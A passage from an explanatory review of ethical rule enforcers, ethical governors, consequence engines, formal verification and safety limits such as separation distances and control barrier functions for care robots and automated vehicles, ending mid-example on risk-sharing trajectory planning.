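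The rules are stored separately from the robot's main software, and an administrator can replace them while the robot is running. A rehabilitation centre could add an exception for one patient without reprogramming the robot. But a hurried change could introduce a conflict between rules, so the new rules would need the same checks as the old ones. An accident investigator would also need to know which version was active when the accident happened.

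### What the tests measured

De Sanctis and colleagues tested the enforcer on 750 cases with randomly chosen conditions, and it returned the expected duty in all of them. The expected answers came from the same nested reading of the rules, so the result shows that the software follows the formalised rules, but not that the rules are good. For example, "show the next exercise" would count as a correct answer in the case of the painful knee.

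The test also left out the robot's perception, because a program on a small wheeled robot supplied the conditions directly. The enforcer ran on a separate workstation connected by Wi-Fi. On a real ward, sensing errors could make the robot fail a patient even if the enforcer applied S2 correctly.

The delays, in milliseconds, were:

| What was timed | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
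| Rule engine alone | 1.68 | 8 | 64 |
| Analysis and planning, including the rule engine | 43.6 | 56 | 297 |
| Whole cycle, from a new condition to the robot receiving a duty | 76.1 | 93 | 104 |

Evaluating the rules took only about 2% of the average cycle. Passing data between programs and preparing requests to the rule engine took much of the rest, so better engineering could probably shorten the cycle.

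The maximum time for analysis and planning is higher than the maximum for the whole cycle because the whole-cycle figures cover only cases that produced a duty, and many new conditions produced none. De Sanctis and colleagues point out that a slow analysis does not delay the robot if there is no duty to send. But the results do not guarantee that a 297-millisecond analysis will never coincide with an urgent duty.

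They call the 76-millisecond delay negligible, which is reasonable for a robot that greets patients and shows them exercises. But a joint controller completes about 76 cycles in that time, so limits on how hard a cup presses against a patient still belong in that faster layer.

The delay also grows with the rule set. The team generated 110 artificial sets with 10 to 60 rules and 2 to 20 clauses per rule, counting the default duty as a clause. They ran 50 tests on each, or 5,500 in total. The rule engine's time grew almost quadratically:

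time ∝ (number of clauses)^2.07

Doubling the number of clauses makes the engine take about four times as long. With 2 clauses per rule, it averaged 3 milliseconds for sets of 10 rules, close to the size of the rehabilitation set, and 15 milliseconds for sets of 40 rules, similar to the largest published set considered. About half of the artificial sets took less than 300 milliseconds, including some with around 300 clauses. Published rule sets are therefore small enough for this method, but a robot that worked in many departments, with exceptions for individual patients, might eventually need a faster engine.

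Finally, the team tried rule S2 on ARI, a real humanoid robot. ARI showed exercises and asked the user whether to rest, stop or continue, as the rule required. The prototype did not implement time limits, so it could not enforce S2's one-minute rest or S5's requirement to alert a nurse if a sleeping patient does not wake within five minutes. The trial shows that the enforcer can trigger behaviour on a humanoid robot, but it covered only one of the nine rules and did not measure whether patients were better off.

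### Language models as assistants to rule writers

Checking tools often report a conflict as a list of events and clock ticks, which a lawyer or nurse may be unable to interpret. In *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu (2025) used a language model to turn these lists into plain explanations and suggest two fixes for each conflict. The formal checker still detects the conflicts and tests the revised rules, so a wrong suggestion does not automatically enter the rule set.

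Two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology tried the tool. Each group had 25 minutes to repair four flawed rules, and then switched to a different set of rules and worked without the language model:

| Rule set | With the language model | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Care robot | 4 of 4 fixed in 12.5 minutes | 2 of 4 fixed when time ran out |
| Forest drone | 4 of 4 fixed in 25 minutes | 2 of 4 fixed when time ran out |

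The participants found the explanations helpful, though some suggestions contained syntax errors. Two groups are too few to estimate the benefit reliably. Both groups also used the language model first, so tiredness may have hurt their later performance, although practice could have helped it.

The study counted repaired conflicts and did not judge whether the new rules were ethically better. A team could resolve the conflict between the smoke alarm and the refused call by deleting the ban on calling without consent. The checker would accept this, but the woman on the floor would lose her right to refuse help. People need to review what would be lost with each suggested fix, especially if it is the quickest way to clear the error message.

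Language models can also help with the meanings of words. A logic checker cannot rule out a robot opening and closing the same door at once unless someone specifies that restriction, and De Sanctis and colleagues had to write it by hand. Kleijwegt and colleagues report that earlier work used language models to identify relationships in meaning between a robot's capabilities, which made the formal analysis more accurate.

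Some terms are difficult because they are matters of degree. The rule about curtains treats a user as either highly distressed or not, although distress can increase gradually. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) proposes writing such rules in fuzzy logic, which allows a statement to be partly true. This could keep the robot's behaviour from changing suddenly when a distress score rises by one point. Someone still has to decide how much distress justifies a given loss of privacy.

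### Who chooses the rules

Townsend and colleagues want users, carers, advocacy groups, community leaders and members of the public to help write the rules. They argue that this makes the rules more legitimate even if the participants still disagree. Calinescu and colleagues add that a project may have to be cancelled if its stakeholders cannot agree, which they consider a good outcome because it prevents the release of a robot that would violate people's norms. A company that has already paid to develop the robot may be less willing to accept cancellation.

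The nine rehabilitation rules had a much narrower review. De Sanctis and colleagues interviewed four academics in computing-related fields, all of whom had published on SLEEC rules, but no patients or nurses. The reviewers improved the set, for example by proposing a rule for patients who complain of tiredness and a further exception for those who prefer to exercise in silence. They disagreed about a rule that keeps the robot from sharing a patient's data without her consent. Two thought the rule protected her autonomy, while a third considered it a legal requirement that did not promote autonomy. De Sanctis and colleagues agreed with the third.

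Patients might have raised other objections. Under rule S6, if a patient asks for food outside her dietary plan, the robot explains why she should follow the plan and delivers the planned meal. It may bring a different approved dish if her exercise results allow it or if she is particularly distressed. De Sanctis and colleagues acknowledge that refusing her request compromises her autonomy and dignity. Some patients might accept this to control their diabetes, but others might say that an adult may choose her own lunch and should not have to become distressed to get a different one.

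The person affected could help resolve the conflict when it arises. Townsend, Parnell and Getir Yaman (2025) explore this approach in *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, and De Sanctis and colleagues suggest that their enforcer could eventually let a user negotiate a duty with the robot. A patient could ask for a compromise, such as a smaller portion of the food she wants. But negotiation takes time and requires her to be awake and able to express herself, so someone still has to write the rules for patients who are asleep, confused or unconscious.

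## Ethical governors that predict the consequences of actions

People who write rules for a robot have to foresee the situations it will meet. Suppose a patient gets out of bed at night and walks towards a puddle of spilled tea, and no rule mentions puddles. A robot that predicted she would slip might still help by calling out or moving into her path. Some researchers have tried to give robots this ability with an ethical governor, a component that evaluates each action before the robot carries it out, often by predicting the outcome. The governor blocks or replaces unacceptable actions.

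### Arkin's governor for military robots

The approach began in the late 2000s, when Ronald Arkin and his group at the Georgia Institute of Technology designed a governor for armed robots. They named it after the device that kept James Watt's steam engines within set limits.

The robot's ordinary software proposes an attack. The governor checks the proposal against prohibitions, which come from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement, and obligations, which come from the rules of engagement alone. It blocks the attack if any prohibition applies or if no obligation does. Otherwise, it compares weapons and aiming points to find the combination that would do the least unintended damage. If even that damage would be too great for the military value of the target, the governor blocks the attack.

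Arkin's group tested the governor in simulation. In one mission, an uncrewed aircraft found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, and its control software ordered an attack. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a protected cultural site. In another, an enemy convoy was close to a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor chose an aiming point that spared both buildings but could still kill the people in the taxi. It allowed this risk because the researchers had set in advance how much harm to civilians a target of that value could justify.

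The design assumes that the robot can identify its targets accurately and estimate how certain it is. If it mistook mourners for soldiers, the governor would apply the laws of war to a false description of the scene. Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that he did not know whether the US Department of Defense would use the architecture. He also told Robohub, a robotics news site, that his group had developed an "intervening" governor for health care.

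### How a consequence engine works

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, gave a robot a simulator of itself and its surroundings, which they call a consequence engine. It repeats four steps every half second:

1. List the actions the robot could take next.
2. Simulate each one over the next ten seconds, including the movements of anyone nearby.
3. Score the predicted danger to the robot and to the others.
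4. Pass the scores to the robot's controller, which chooses an action.

Winfield and colleagues explain the scoring with an example in which a robot and a person are both approaching a hole. A score of 0 means a safe outcome, 4 means a low-speed collision and 10 means a fall into the hole.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The person falls |
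| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls |

If the person would be equally safe whatever the robot did, the robot chooses an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the action least dangerous for the person. In this case it goes right and deliberately collides with her, which an ordinary collision-avoidance program would never do.

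The result depends heavily on the score given to a collision. A designer who thought that a bump could kill a frail patient might also score it 10. All four actions would then be equally bad for the patient, so the robot would choose one that was safe for itself and let her fall.

The time available for simulation limits how many actions the engine can consider. The simulator runs about 600 times faster than real time, so in half a second it can cover 300 seconds of simulated movement:

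number of actions = (0.5 s × 600) / 10 s = 30

Looking 20 seconds ahead would halve the number of actions. The engine runs in parallel with the robot's controller, so the controller can send motor commands without waiting for it.

### One robot in danger, then two

Winfield and colleagues tested the engine on small wheeled robots in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres. The hole was a 60-centimetre square that existed only in software, and other robots stood in for the humans. These robots could avoid obstacles but could not detect the hole, so the rescuer could save one by getting in its way and making it turn aside.

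With nobody else in the arena, the rescuer always avoided the hole. When one other robot headed for the hole, the rescuer diverted it in every run and then continued to its own goal. The paper does not give the number of runs for either trial. In a third trial, two robots headed for the hole at about the same time. Winfield (2014), in a blog post also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, breaks down the 33 runs:

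| Result | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Saved both | 3 | 9% |
| Saved one | 16 | 48% |
| Saved neither | 14 | 42% |

In the 14 complete failures, the rescuer had enough time to save one robot. It started towards one, detected danger to the other and changed course, losing the time it needed. The engine chose an action every half second without storing its previous choice or favouring either robot. Most of the successes depended on luck, because small differences in starting time and position sometimes made one robot's danger appear first, and the rescuer had committed to saving that robot before it detected danger to the other.

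The team left out a rule for choosing between the two because they thought ethicists should write it. Without such a rule, the robot often saved nobody. Picking one of the two at random and sticking with that choice would probably have prevented most of these failures, without anyone having to decide whose life mattered more.

The trials also made prediction easier than it would be on a ward. Overhead cameras tracked every robot, a laptop ran the simulation, and the programmers had put the hole on the map. The engine assumed that the other robots would keep moving in a straight line at the same speed. They did not do so exactly, but they moved only about 3.5 centimetres in the half second between updates, so the engine could correct its predictions as its robot approached. A person walking at 1.6 metres a second would cover 80 centimetres in that time.

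### An ethical layer for humanoid robots

In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) moved the idea to small humanoid NAO robots. One robot had an "ethical layer" that checked its options about once a second, and another played the human. The arena contained two tables, A and B, and the researchers designated one of them as dangerous.

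The robot's controller first inferred which table the human was heading for from the direction of its gaze. It then proposed going to either table or to one of three points on the human's predicted path. For each option, the ethical layer simulated where both robots would end up and calculated how safe they would be:

safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

Here d is the distance in metres from the dangerous table. Safety is close to 1 far from the table and 0.5 at 25 centimetres. If the human's predicted safety was 0.75 or less, meaning about 36 centimetres or less from the table, the layer scored the option on that value alone. Above 0.75, the score depended on the robot's own safety and on whether it was obeying an order.

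This scoring was meant to reproduce Asimov's laws, which Vanderelst and Winfield used as a convenient test without endorsing them. They ran four experiments with the same code:

| Situation | What the robot did |
|---|---|
| Its goal was the dangerous table, and the human stayed put | Went to the safe table |
| The human ordered it to the dangerous table | Obeyed |
| The human walked towards the dangerous table | Went closer to the danger itself and blocked the way |
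| The same, but the human had ordered it to the other table | Blocked the way first, then obeyed |

So the robot put human safety before obedience, and obedience before its own safety. But the "human" walked at 3 centimetres a second and always looked towards its destination. A patient who glanced at the window on her way to the bathroom could mislead a robot that used this method.

To prevent needless switching, the layer imposed an option only if its score was at least 0.2 higher than the next best. This might have helped the indecisive 2014 robot, but none of the four experiments tested this by putting two humans in danger. If two rescues had nearly equal scores, neither would pass the 0.2 test, so the designers would still need a way to break the tie.

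According to an article on Robohub, the consequence engine determines only "what not to do". Bremner, Dennis and colleagues argue in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* that vetoing actions is not enough, because a person can come to harm when the robot does nothing. If the care robot's controller proposes only "continue to room 12" and "wait", vetoing both will not keep the patient away from the puddle.

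They therefore added a planner to the ethical layer. When all the controller's options would leave the human too close to danger, the planner proposes three places where the robot could intercept her, and the layer simulates those too. They also replaced the single score with a fixed order of comparisons. The layer first compares how far each option would leave the human from danger, and considers the robot's task only if the options are equally acceptable by that measure. With a single score, a large enough gain in the task could outweigh a small increase in danger, depending on the weights. The fixed order prevents this and is easier to explain to an accident investigator. The layer logs each option, its measurements and the comparison that decided the choice.

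### What formal verification proved

Thirty-three runs cannot cover every situation. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) used a model checker, a program that explores every possible run of a system, to find out whether a consequence engine always follows its priorities. Their tool could check only Java programs with a finite number of states, so they wrote a new version of the engine and replaced the arena with a five-by-five grid with the hole in the middle. The robot could reach any square in one move, and each of two humans had a 50% chance of stepping towards the hole at each turn.

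The checker proved that the robot always reached its goal. It could not prove that the humans never fell, because in some situations the hole lay between the robot and the human in danger. Dennis and colleagues instead proved that if the robot believed that a human was in danger and that it had a safe path to that human, the human did not fall.

Someone who read only the theorem could think the robot much more protective than it was. A second tool calculated that one human never fell, while the other fell with a probability of 0.71875. The robot's first move always took it to a far corner, from which the hole blocked its way to the second human. The proof remained true in these cases because its condition, that the robot has a safe path, was not met.

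The team also tested the engine without the grid. They gave it four abstract actions, each with any combination of four predicted outcomes: the human or the robot falling into the hole, or either of them colliding with something. That makes 16 possibilities per action and 16⁴ = 65,536 cases in all. The engine selected an action predicted to send the human into the hole only when every other action was predicted to do the same.

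This result holds in any environment, but only for predicted outcomes. If the simulator wrongly predicts that a patient will stop before the puddle, she may slip even though the engine followed its priorities correctly. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on the simulator. Their engine also looked only one action ahead, so it could move into a position from which every further action was bad. It treated a given outcome as equally harmful in all circumstances, and people had to supply the order of priorities.

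*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) deals with choices between whole plans. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) explains that the software ranks principles such as "do no harm" and "do not damage property", then picks the plan that violates them least. In earlier work on autonomous vehicles, the team had proved that such software never carries out a plan labelled unethical if it has an ethical one. This guarantee depends on something outside the software labelling each plan with the principles it would break. If nobody labels a harmful plan as harmful, the software can choose it without violating the theorem.

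Bremner and colleagues verified by model checking that the decision rules of their humanoid robot followed Asimov's laws. They write that they can show a robot acts "for the right reasons", but not that it always does the right thing in an unpredictable world. The checker took as inputs the results of numerical comparisons, such as which option kept the human further from danger, so it could miss a bug in the code that calculated those distances. The proof also assumed that no two options had exactly the same measurements.

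### A governor that reads descriptions of tasks

A governor from March 2026 does without the simulation. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, trained a small language model on short descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. It reads a description of a robot arm's task and calculates a risk score:

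risk = 0.6 × P(unsafe) + 0.2 × uncertainty + 0.2 × variance

P(unsafe) is the model's probability that the task is unacceptable. Uncertainty is 1 minus the probability of the more likely answer, and variance measures how far apart the two probabilities are. If the risk reaches a set threshold, the arm moves to a safe position instead of doing the task.

With only two possible answers, P(unsafe) determines the other two terms in the formula, and the risk score always rises as P(unsafe) rises. A threshold on the score therefore has the same effect as a threshold on P(unsafe), and the other terms never change which of two tasks gets the higher risk score.

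The reported results, which apparently come from written examples rather than robot trials, are:

| | Judged acceptable | Judged unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable (1,497) | 1,173 | 324 |
| Unacceptable (1,285) | 419 | 866 |

The model classified 73% of tasks correctly but missed 419 of the 1,285 unacceptable ones, about a third. During training, its error on familiar examples fell from about 0.62 to below 0.05, while its error on new ones rose from about 0.55 to nearly 1.75. This usually means that a model has memorised its examples instead of learning something general. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut acknowledge the overfitting but call it consistent with a conservative safety filter. A conservative filter should make more false alarms than misses, but this model made more misses. A lower threshold would catch more of the unacceptable tasks but also stop more of the harmless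 ones.

The governor does not observe the physical scene either, so "Give the patient her tea" gets the same score whether she is sitting up or asleep. It could at most screen out requests that are objectionable as worded, and its designers intend it to work alongside safety systems that use sensors. The consequence engine, by contrast, can predict a collision but cannot tell that a request is cruel.

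### Adding up small deviations

Most governors judge one action or a short sequence at a time, so they can miss harm that builds up. Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, published in May, propose keeping a running total. Each norm gets a number that is negative when the robot violates it, and the deviation at any moment is the weighted sum of the violations. The total over time, which they call "mechanical guilt", is:

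G = D₀ + γD₁ + γ²D₂ + …

D is the deviation at each step, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Suppose a care robot comes 2 centimetres too close to patients 50 times during a shift. With γ = 1, these breaches add up to 100, compared with 10 for a single 10-centimetre breach. A supervisor could see from the total that the robot keeps crowding people, even though each incident looks trivial.

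If γ is less than 1, the formula gives later breaches less weight. At γ = 0.99, a breach at step 100 counts 37% as much as the same breach at the start. Discounting makes sense when planning for an uncertain future, but it is a strange way to record a robot's conduct.

A filter also corrects each action before it reaches the motors. It looks for the action that minimises:

(change from the original action)² + η × deviation

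η sets the strength of the correction. If the only norm is a speed limit with a weight of 1, the filter removes at most η/2 metres per second of excess speed. With η = 0.4, it fully corrects an excess of 0.1 metres per second but only reduces an excess of 0.5 to 0.3. The filter therefore leaves the worst violations partly uncorrected unless the designer chooses a large enough η. The basic filter also does not use the running total, so a robot with a long record of breaches gets the same correction as one with none.

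Batzorig and colleagues simulated four agents crossing a shared space, with 200 runs for each version of the filter:

| Norms in the filter | Time steps with a near-collision | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.7% | 96.4% |
| Each agent's own conduct | 17.9% | 95.8% |
| Also the distance between agents | 3.1% | 92.2% |
| Also deadlock of the whole group | 2.4% | 91.5% |

Regulating each agent separately achieved little, because the danger arose when their paths crossed. A hospital with six delivery robots could have the same problem if it tested each robot alone. But the agents were simulated and had simple movements, and Batzorig and colleagues did not compare their filter with other safety methods or try it on physical robots. They also acknowledge that someone has to specify the norms in advance.

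### Whether robots should reason about ethics at all

In a 2019 paper, Aimee van Wynsberghe, who adapted value-sensitive design to care robots, and the philosopher Scott Robbins objected to building artificial moral agents at all. They examined the reasons researchers give for building them, including that such machines are inevitable, would prevent harm, would earn public trust and might reason better than people, and found none of them convincing. They argued that a robot that prevents harm needs to be safe, and that calling its safety functions "moral" only adds confusion about who is responsible. They wanted companies to stop developing such machines for sale until researchers had provided better reasons.

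The experiments with the hole partly support this objection, because an engineer could describe the rescuer without using the word "ethics", as a collision-avoidance system that covers other people's collisions as well as its own. Charisi and colleagues raise a broader worry that people may build AI systems to behave unethically or cause them to do so, deliberately or by accident.

The philosopher Paul Formosa and the computing researcher Malcolm Ryan replied in 2021 that robots in social settings will need some moral skills. They prefer to ask which kinds of moral machine are appropriate, in which settings and for what purposes, rather than accept or reject them all. Vanderelst and Winfield point out that engineers can inspect and verify a separate ethical layer on its own, which partly reduces the worry about misuse. If a designer has ranked obedience above a patient's safety, an inspector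 can find that ranking more easily in a short list of priorities than in code spread throughout the controller.

Some defenders also claim less for these robots than the critics suppose. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* quotes the view that a robot with a consequence engine can attend to one kind of moral consideration, even if it cannot choose the right action all things considered. Such a robot would be an explicit ethical agent in Moor's sense only within a narrow domain.

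The two sides might agree about a robot that warns a patient about a puddle, but they have more to disagree about if she is leaving the hospital against medical advice. Safety engineering alone cannot determine whether the robot should block the door, because she may have the right to leave. The 2014 consequence engine would also handle this case poorly, because its rule compares only degrees of danger. If it predicted that she would come to harm outside, the robot would try to stop her regardless of her wish to leave.

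## Ethical limits written into motion planning and control

Engineers can write some protections as limits on distance, speed or force, which a motion planner or controller can check in every cycle. Such limits can keep a robot from running into a patient even if it does not understand why she is leaving the hospital.

### How much distance a robot needs

The best-known limit of this kind is the protective separation distance, the smallest gap that lets a robot stop before it touches an approaching person. According to *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance*, the robot updates this distance in real time as it or the person moves. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives the formula from the technical specification ISO/TS 15066:

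S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres a second while the robot moves towards her at 1 metre a second. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to brake at constant deceleration.

| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | How far the person walks while the robot reacts and brakes | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m |
| S_r | How far the robot moves before it starts to brake | 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m |
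| S_s | How far the robot moves while braking | ½ × 1 × 0.3 = 0.15 m |
| C | How far someone can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects her | Depends on the sensor |
| Z_d | Error in the person's measured position | Depends on the sensor |
| Z_r | Error in the robot's own position | Depends on the robot |

The first three terms add up to 0.89 metres, and nearly three quarters of that comes from the person's walking. The specification assumes a walking speed of 1.6 metres a second if the robot does not measure it.

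Slow software increases the distance because both of them keep moving while it runs. If the robot waited for the ethical rule enforcer described earlier, which took 76 milliseconds on average, the extra distance would be:

(1.6 + 1) × 0.076 ≈ 0.20 m

The robot would then have to keep about 1.09 metres away.

Published examples can understate the distance needed in practice. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates a distance of 0.236 metres, before allowances for the sensor, for an industrial arm moving at 5 metres a second. The example assumes a reaction time of 4 milliseconds and a stopping distance of 5 centimetres. Stopping that quickly would require braking at about 25 times the acceleration of gravity, so a real arm would need more room or a lower speed.

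A controller can also use the formula in reverse and calculate how fast the robot may move at the current distance. If S is the distance left after subtracting the allowances for sensing and intrusion, a is the deceleration and T is the reaction time, the maximum speed is:

v_max = √(v_h² + (aT)² + 2aS) − aT − v_h

With the numbers above, the robot may approach at 1 metre a second when it is 0.89 metres away and at about 0.52 metres a second when it is half a metre away. It must stand still at 16 centimetres, which is how far the person walks during the robot's reaction time. The controller needs only a few multiplications and a square root to calculate the speed limit.

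Many factories use a simpler version. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes three zones around a robot. The robot runs at full speed when people are in the outer zone, slows when they enter the middle one and stops when they reach the inner one. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* uses neural networks to locate people in the shared workspace and lets the robot move at the highest speed their positions allow. This saves time, but the speed limit then depends on the networks detecting everyone.

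A care robot cannot hand a patient a cup while keeping its distance from her. For work that involves touching people, ISO/TS 15066 has a separate method that limits force and pressure. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) explains that, under this method, the permitted speed depends on the robot's mass and shape and on a table of maximum forces and pressures. The robot therefore has to switch from keeping its distance to limiting force and pressure when the patient reaches for the cup, and software has to recognise that she wants it.

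ISO 10218 now contains these rules, but its part on robots excludes healthcare robots and service robots that interact with the public (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026, *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*). Designers of a hospital robot can borrow the calculation, but they have to justify applying an industrial walking speed and industrial force limits to frail patients.

### Control barrier functions

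An arm usually has to respect several limits at once while it gets on with its task. A control barrier function is a mathematical way to do this. The designer chooses a function h of the robot's state x, which might include its joint positions and the distance to the nearest person. The robot is safe as long as:

h(x) ≥ 0

For example, if the robot's hand must stay at least 10 centimetres from a patient's face, h is the distance to her face minus 0.10 metres. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) gives the condition that keeps the robot inside this safe set. In every safe state, there must be a command u for which:

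rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

Here α is a function that is zero when h is zero and grows with h. The condition allows h to fall quickly when the hand is far away, more slowly as it gets closer, and not at all at the limit. If α(h) = 2h and the patient keeps still, the limits are:

| Distance from face | h | Fastest permitted approach |
|---|---|---|
| 60 cm | 0.50 | 1.0 m/s |
| 35 cm | 0.25 | 0.5 m/s |
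| 20 cm | 0.10 | 0.2 m/s |
| 10 cm | 0 | 0 |

*Survey Paper on Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a stricter condition that makes every level of h a barrier. In this example, a hand 60 centimetres away could never move closer, so it could not deliver the cup.

The controller then solves a small optimisation problem in each cycle. It looks for the command u that minimises

(u − intended command)²

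while satisfying the condition on h. Suppose the hand is 20 centimetres from the patient's face, and the planner wants it to move towards her at 0.4 metres a second and sideways at 0.3. The controller cuts the approach to 0.2 metres a second and leaves the sideways movement alone. If the intended command is already safe, the controller does not change it. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) shows how to put the robot's goals and its safety conditions into one such problem and solve it in real time.

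Unlike the filter that Batzorig and colleagues proposed, this controller treats safety as a constraint, so it is not allowed to violate that constraint to stay closer to the intended command.

The condition can also require the robot to move away. If the patient leans forward at 0.5 metres a second when the hand is 20 centimetres from her face, the hand must retreat at 0.3 metres a second. If a wall is in the way, or the motors cannot reverse the arm in time, no command satisfies the condition. The designer has to rule out such states, for instance by making h depend on speed as well as distance so that the arm starts braking earlier.

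The guarantee also weakens if the robot does not move exactly as commanded. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a disturbed robot stays inside a slightly larger set. If the hand in the example can move up to 0.05 metres a second faster than commanded, it may come 2.5 centimetres closer than the limit allows (0.05 / 2 = 0.025 metres). The designer can compensate by setting the limit at 12.5 centimetres.

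A robot can obey the condition and still fail at its task. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) describes how a robot can settle in an unwanted position. If a bed rail lies between the hand and the cup, the controller may remove all movement towards the rail and leave the hand opposite the cup. The hand returns to the same spot even if someone nudges it sideways, so a motion planner has to find a way round the rail.

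People still choose the numbers. A larger α lets the hand approach faster and brake later, which may frighten a patient even if it never touches her. Some patients may want the hand to stay 30 centimetres away. The mathematics can enforce that distance or a shorter one, but the hospital has to judge which one respects the patient.

### A simple controller as backup

The condition on h requires a reliable model of how the robot responds to commands. When a complex program such as a neural network controls the robot, engineers can add a simple backup controller that they have verified separately. Lui Sha and his colleagues developed this arrangement, called Simplex, in the 1990s.

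A monitor checks in every cycle whether the backup could still keep the robot safe if the complex program ran for one more cycle. If not, the backup takes over. Suppose a neural network moves a hand towards a patient's face at 0.5 metres a second, and the backup can brake at 5 metres per second squared:

braking distance = 0.5² / (2 × 5) = 0.025 m

If the robot's hand must stop 10 centimetres from a person's face and the monitor runs every millisecond, the backup takes over when the hand is just over 12.5 centimetres away. The engineers' proof covers only the monitor and the backup, so retraining the network does not invalidate it.

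The proof holds only if the backup is safe in every state where it might take over. Braking is a good backup for a light arm, but the humanoid that Sun and colleagues studied often hit something or fell during an emergency stop. Such a robot may need several backups, or a monitor that keeps it out of positions from which it cannot stop safely. If the monitor is too cautious, the robot will keep stopping in the corridor and deliver less water.

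### Duties as constraints, outcomes as costs

The limits described so far protect whoever is nearby, but a vehicle can sometimes make one person safer only by putting another at greater risk. Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, show how to express such choices in the mathematics already used to steer automated cars. Thornton, Pan and colleagues (2017) developed the approach in *Incorporating Ethical Considerations Into Automated Vehicle Control*.

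A car's controller typically chooses the steering commands with the lowest total cost over the next few moments:

cost = C₁ × (sum of squared distances from the desired path) + C₂ × (sum of changes in steering angle)

A larger C₂ makes the ride smoother but lets the car stray further from its path. Gerdes and Thornton compare this weighing of results to consequentialism, the view that the right action is the one with the best outcome. They compare constraints, which rule out some actions whatever the benefit, to duties. Not hitting a pedestrian is a duty, so they make it a constraint. A designer could instead penalize a collision a million times as heavily as a sharp turn, but such a large difference can make the calculation unstable and cause abrupt steering.

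Sometimes no action satisfies every constraint. Designers can allow for this with soft constraints, which normally hold but become very large penalties when the problem has no solution. The size of each penalty determines which duty the controller sets aside. Gerdes and Thornton propose that a car should avoid hitting pedestrians and cyclists above all, then other vehicles, then other objects.

They would treat most traffic laws as costs because people already weigh these laws against other aims. In one of their simulations, an obstacle blocks the car's lane on a two-lane road. If the lane markings are hard constraints, the car stops behind the obstacle and adds to the blockage. If they are soft constraints, the car can pass on the left when there is no oncoming traffic, or use the shoulder. Thornton (2018), in *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, tested such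 choices on a real vehicle facing an obstructed lane and a double yellow line. She also used value-sensitive design to develop speed control for a pedestrian crossing and tested it on a closed course.

Gerdes and Thornton propose that cars avoid collisions without estimating how badly each person would be hurt. They cite Noah Goodall's example of a car that hits a motorcyclist wearing a helmet instead of one without, because the one with the helmet is more likely to survive. Cars that did this would penalise people for wearing helmets.

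### A planner that divides risk

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, took on the estimate of harm that Gerdes and Thornton wanted to avoid. Their planner generates many possible paths and calculates each road user's risk on each path:

risk = probability of a collision × harm

Harm runs from 0 (no injury) to 1 (the worst). The planner estimates it from accident statistics, mainly using the sudden change of speed a person would undergo:

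change of speed for A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos θ)

Here m is mass, v is speed and θ is the angle between the two directions of travel. If a 1,500-kilogram car moving at 10 metres a second hits the back of a bicycle moving at 5 metres a second, and the bicycle and rider together weigh 90 kilograms, the cyclist's speed changes by 4.7 metres a second and the car's by 0.3. The model also classes people outside vehicles as less protected, and does not use age, gender or other personal characteristics.

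The planner combines four measures into one cost:

risk cost = w_B × (average risk − responsibility) + w_E × inequality + w_M × worst harm

Inequality is the average difference between two people's risks. Worst harm is the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however improbable, raised to a power of at least 1. Responsibility reduces the weight of risks that people create themselves, for example by breaking traffic rules. The full cost function also includes comfort and progress towards the destination.

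The planner first discards paths above a maximum acceptable risk if a better one exists. In one example, the car stays behind a slow scooter because overtaking would exceed the limit. If no path is fully acceptable, the planner ignores comfort and progress and considers only risk.

A small example shows why the choice of measure matters. A driverless car is between a cyclist and a truck and can pass closer to one or the other. These are invented numbers:

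| Path | Cyclist's risk | Passenger's risk | Total | Highest individual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer to the cyclist | 1% × 0.8 = 0.008 | 0.2% × 0.5 = 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| Closer to the truck | 0.5% × 0.8 = 0.004 | 1.2% × 0.5 = 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.006 |

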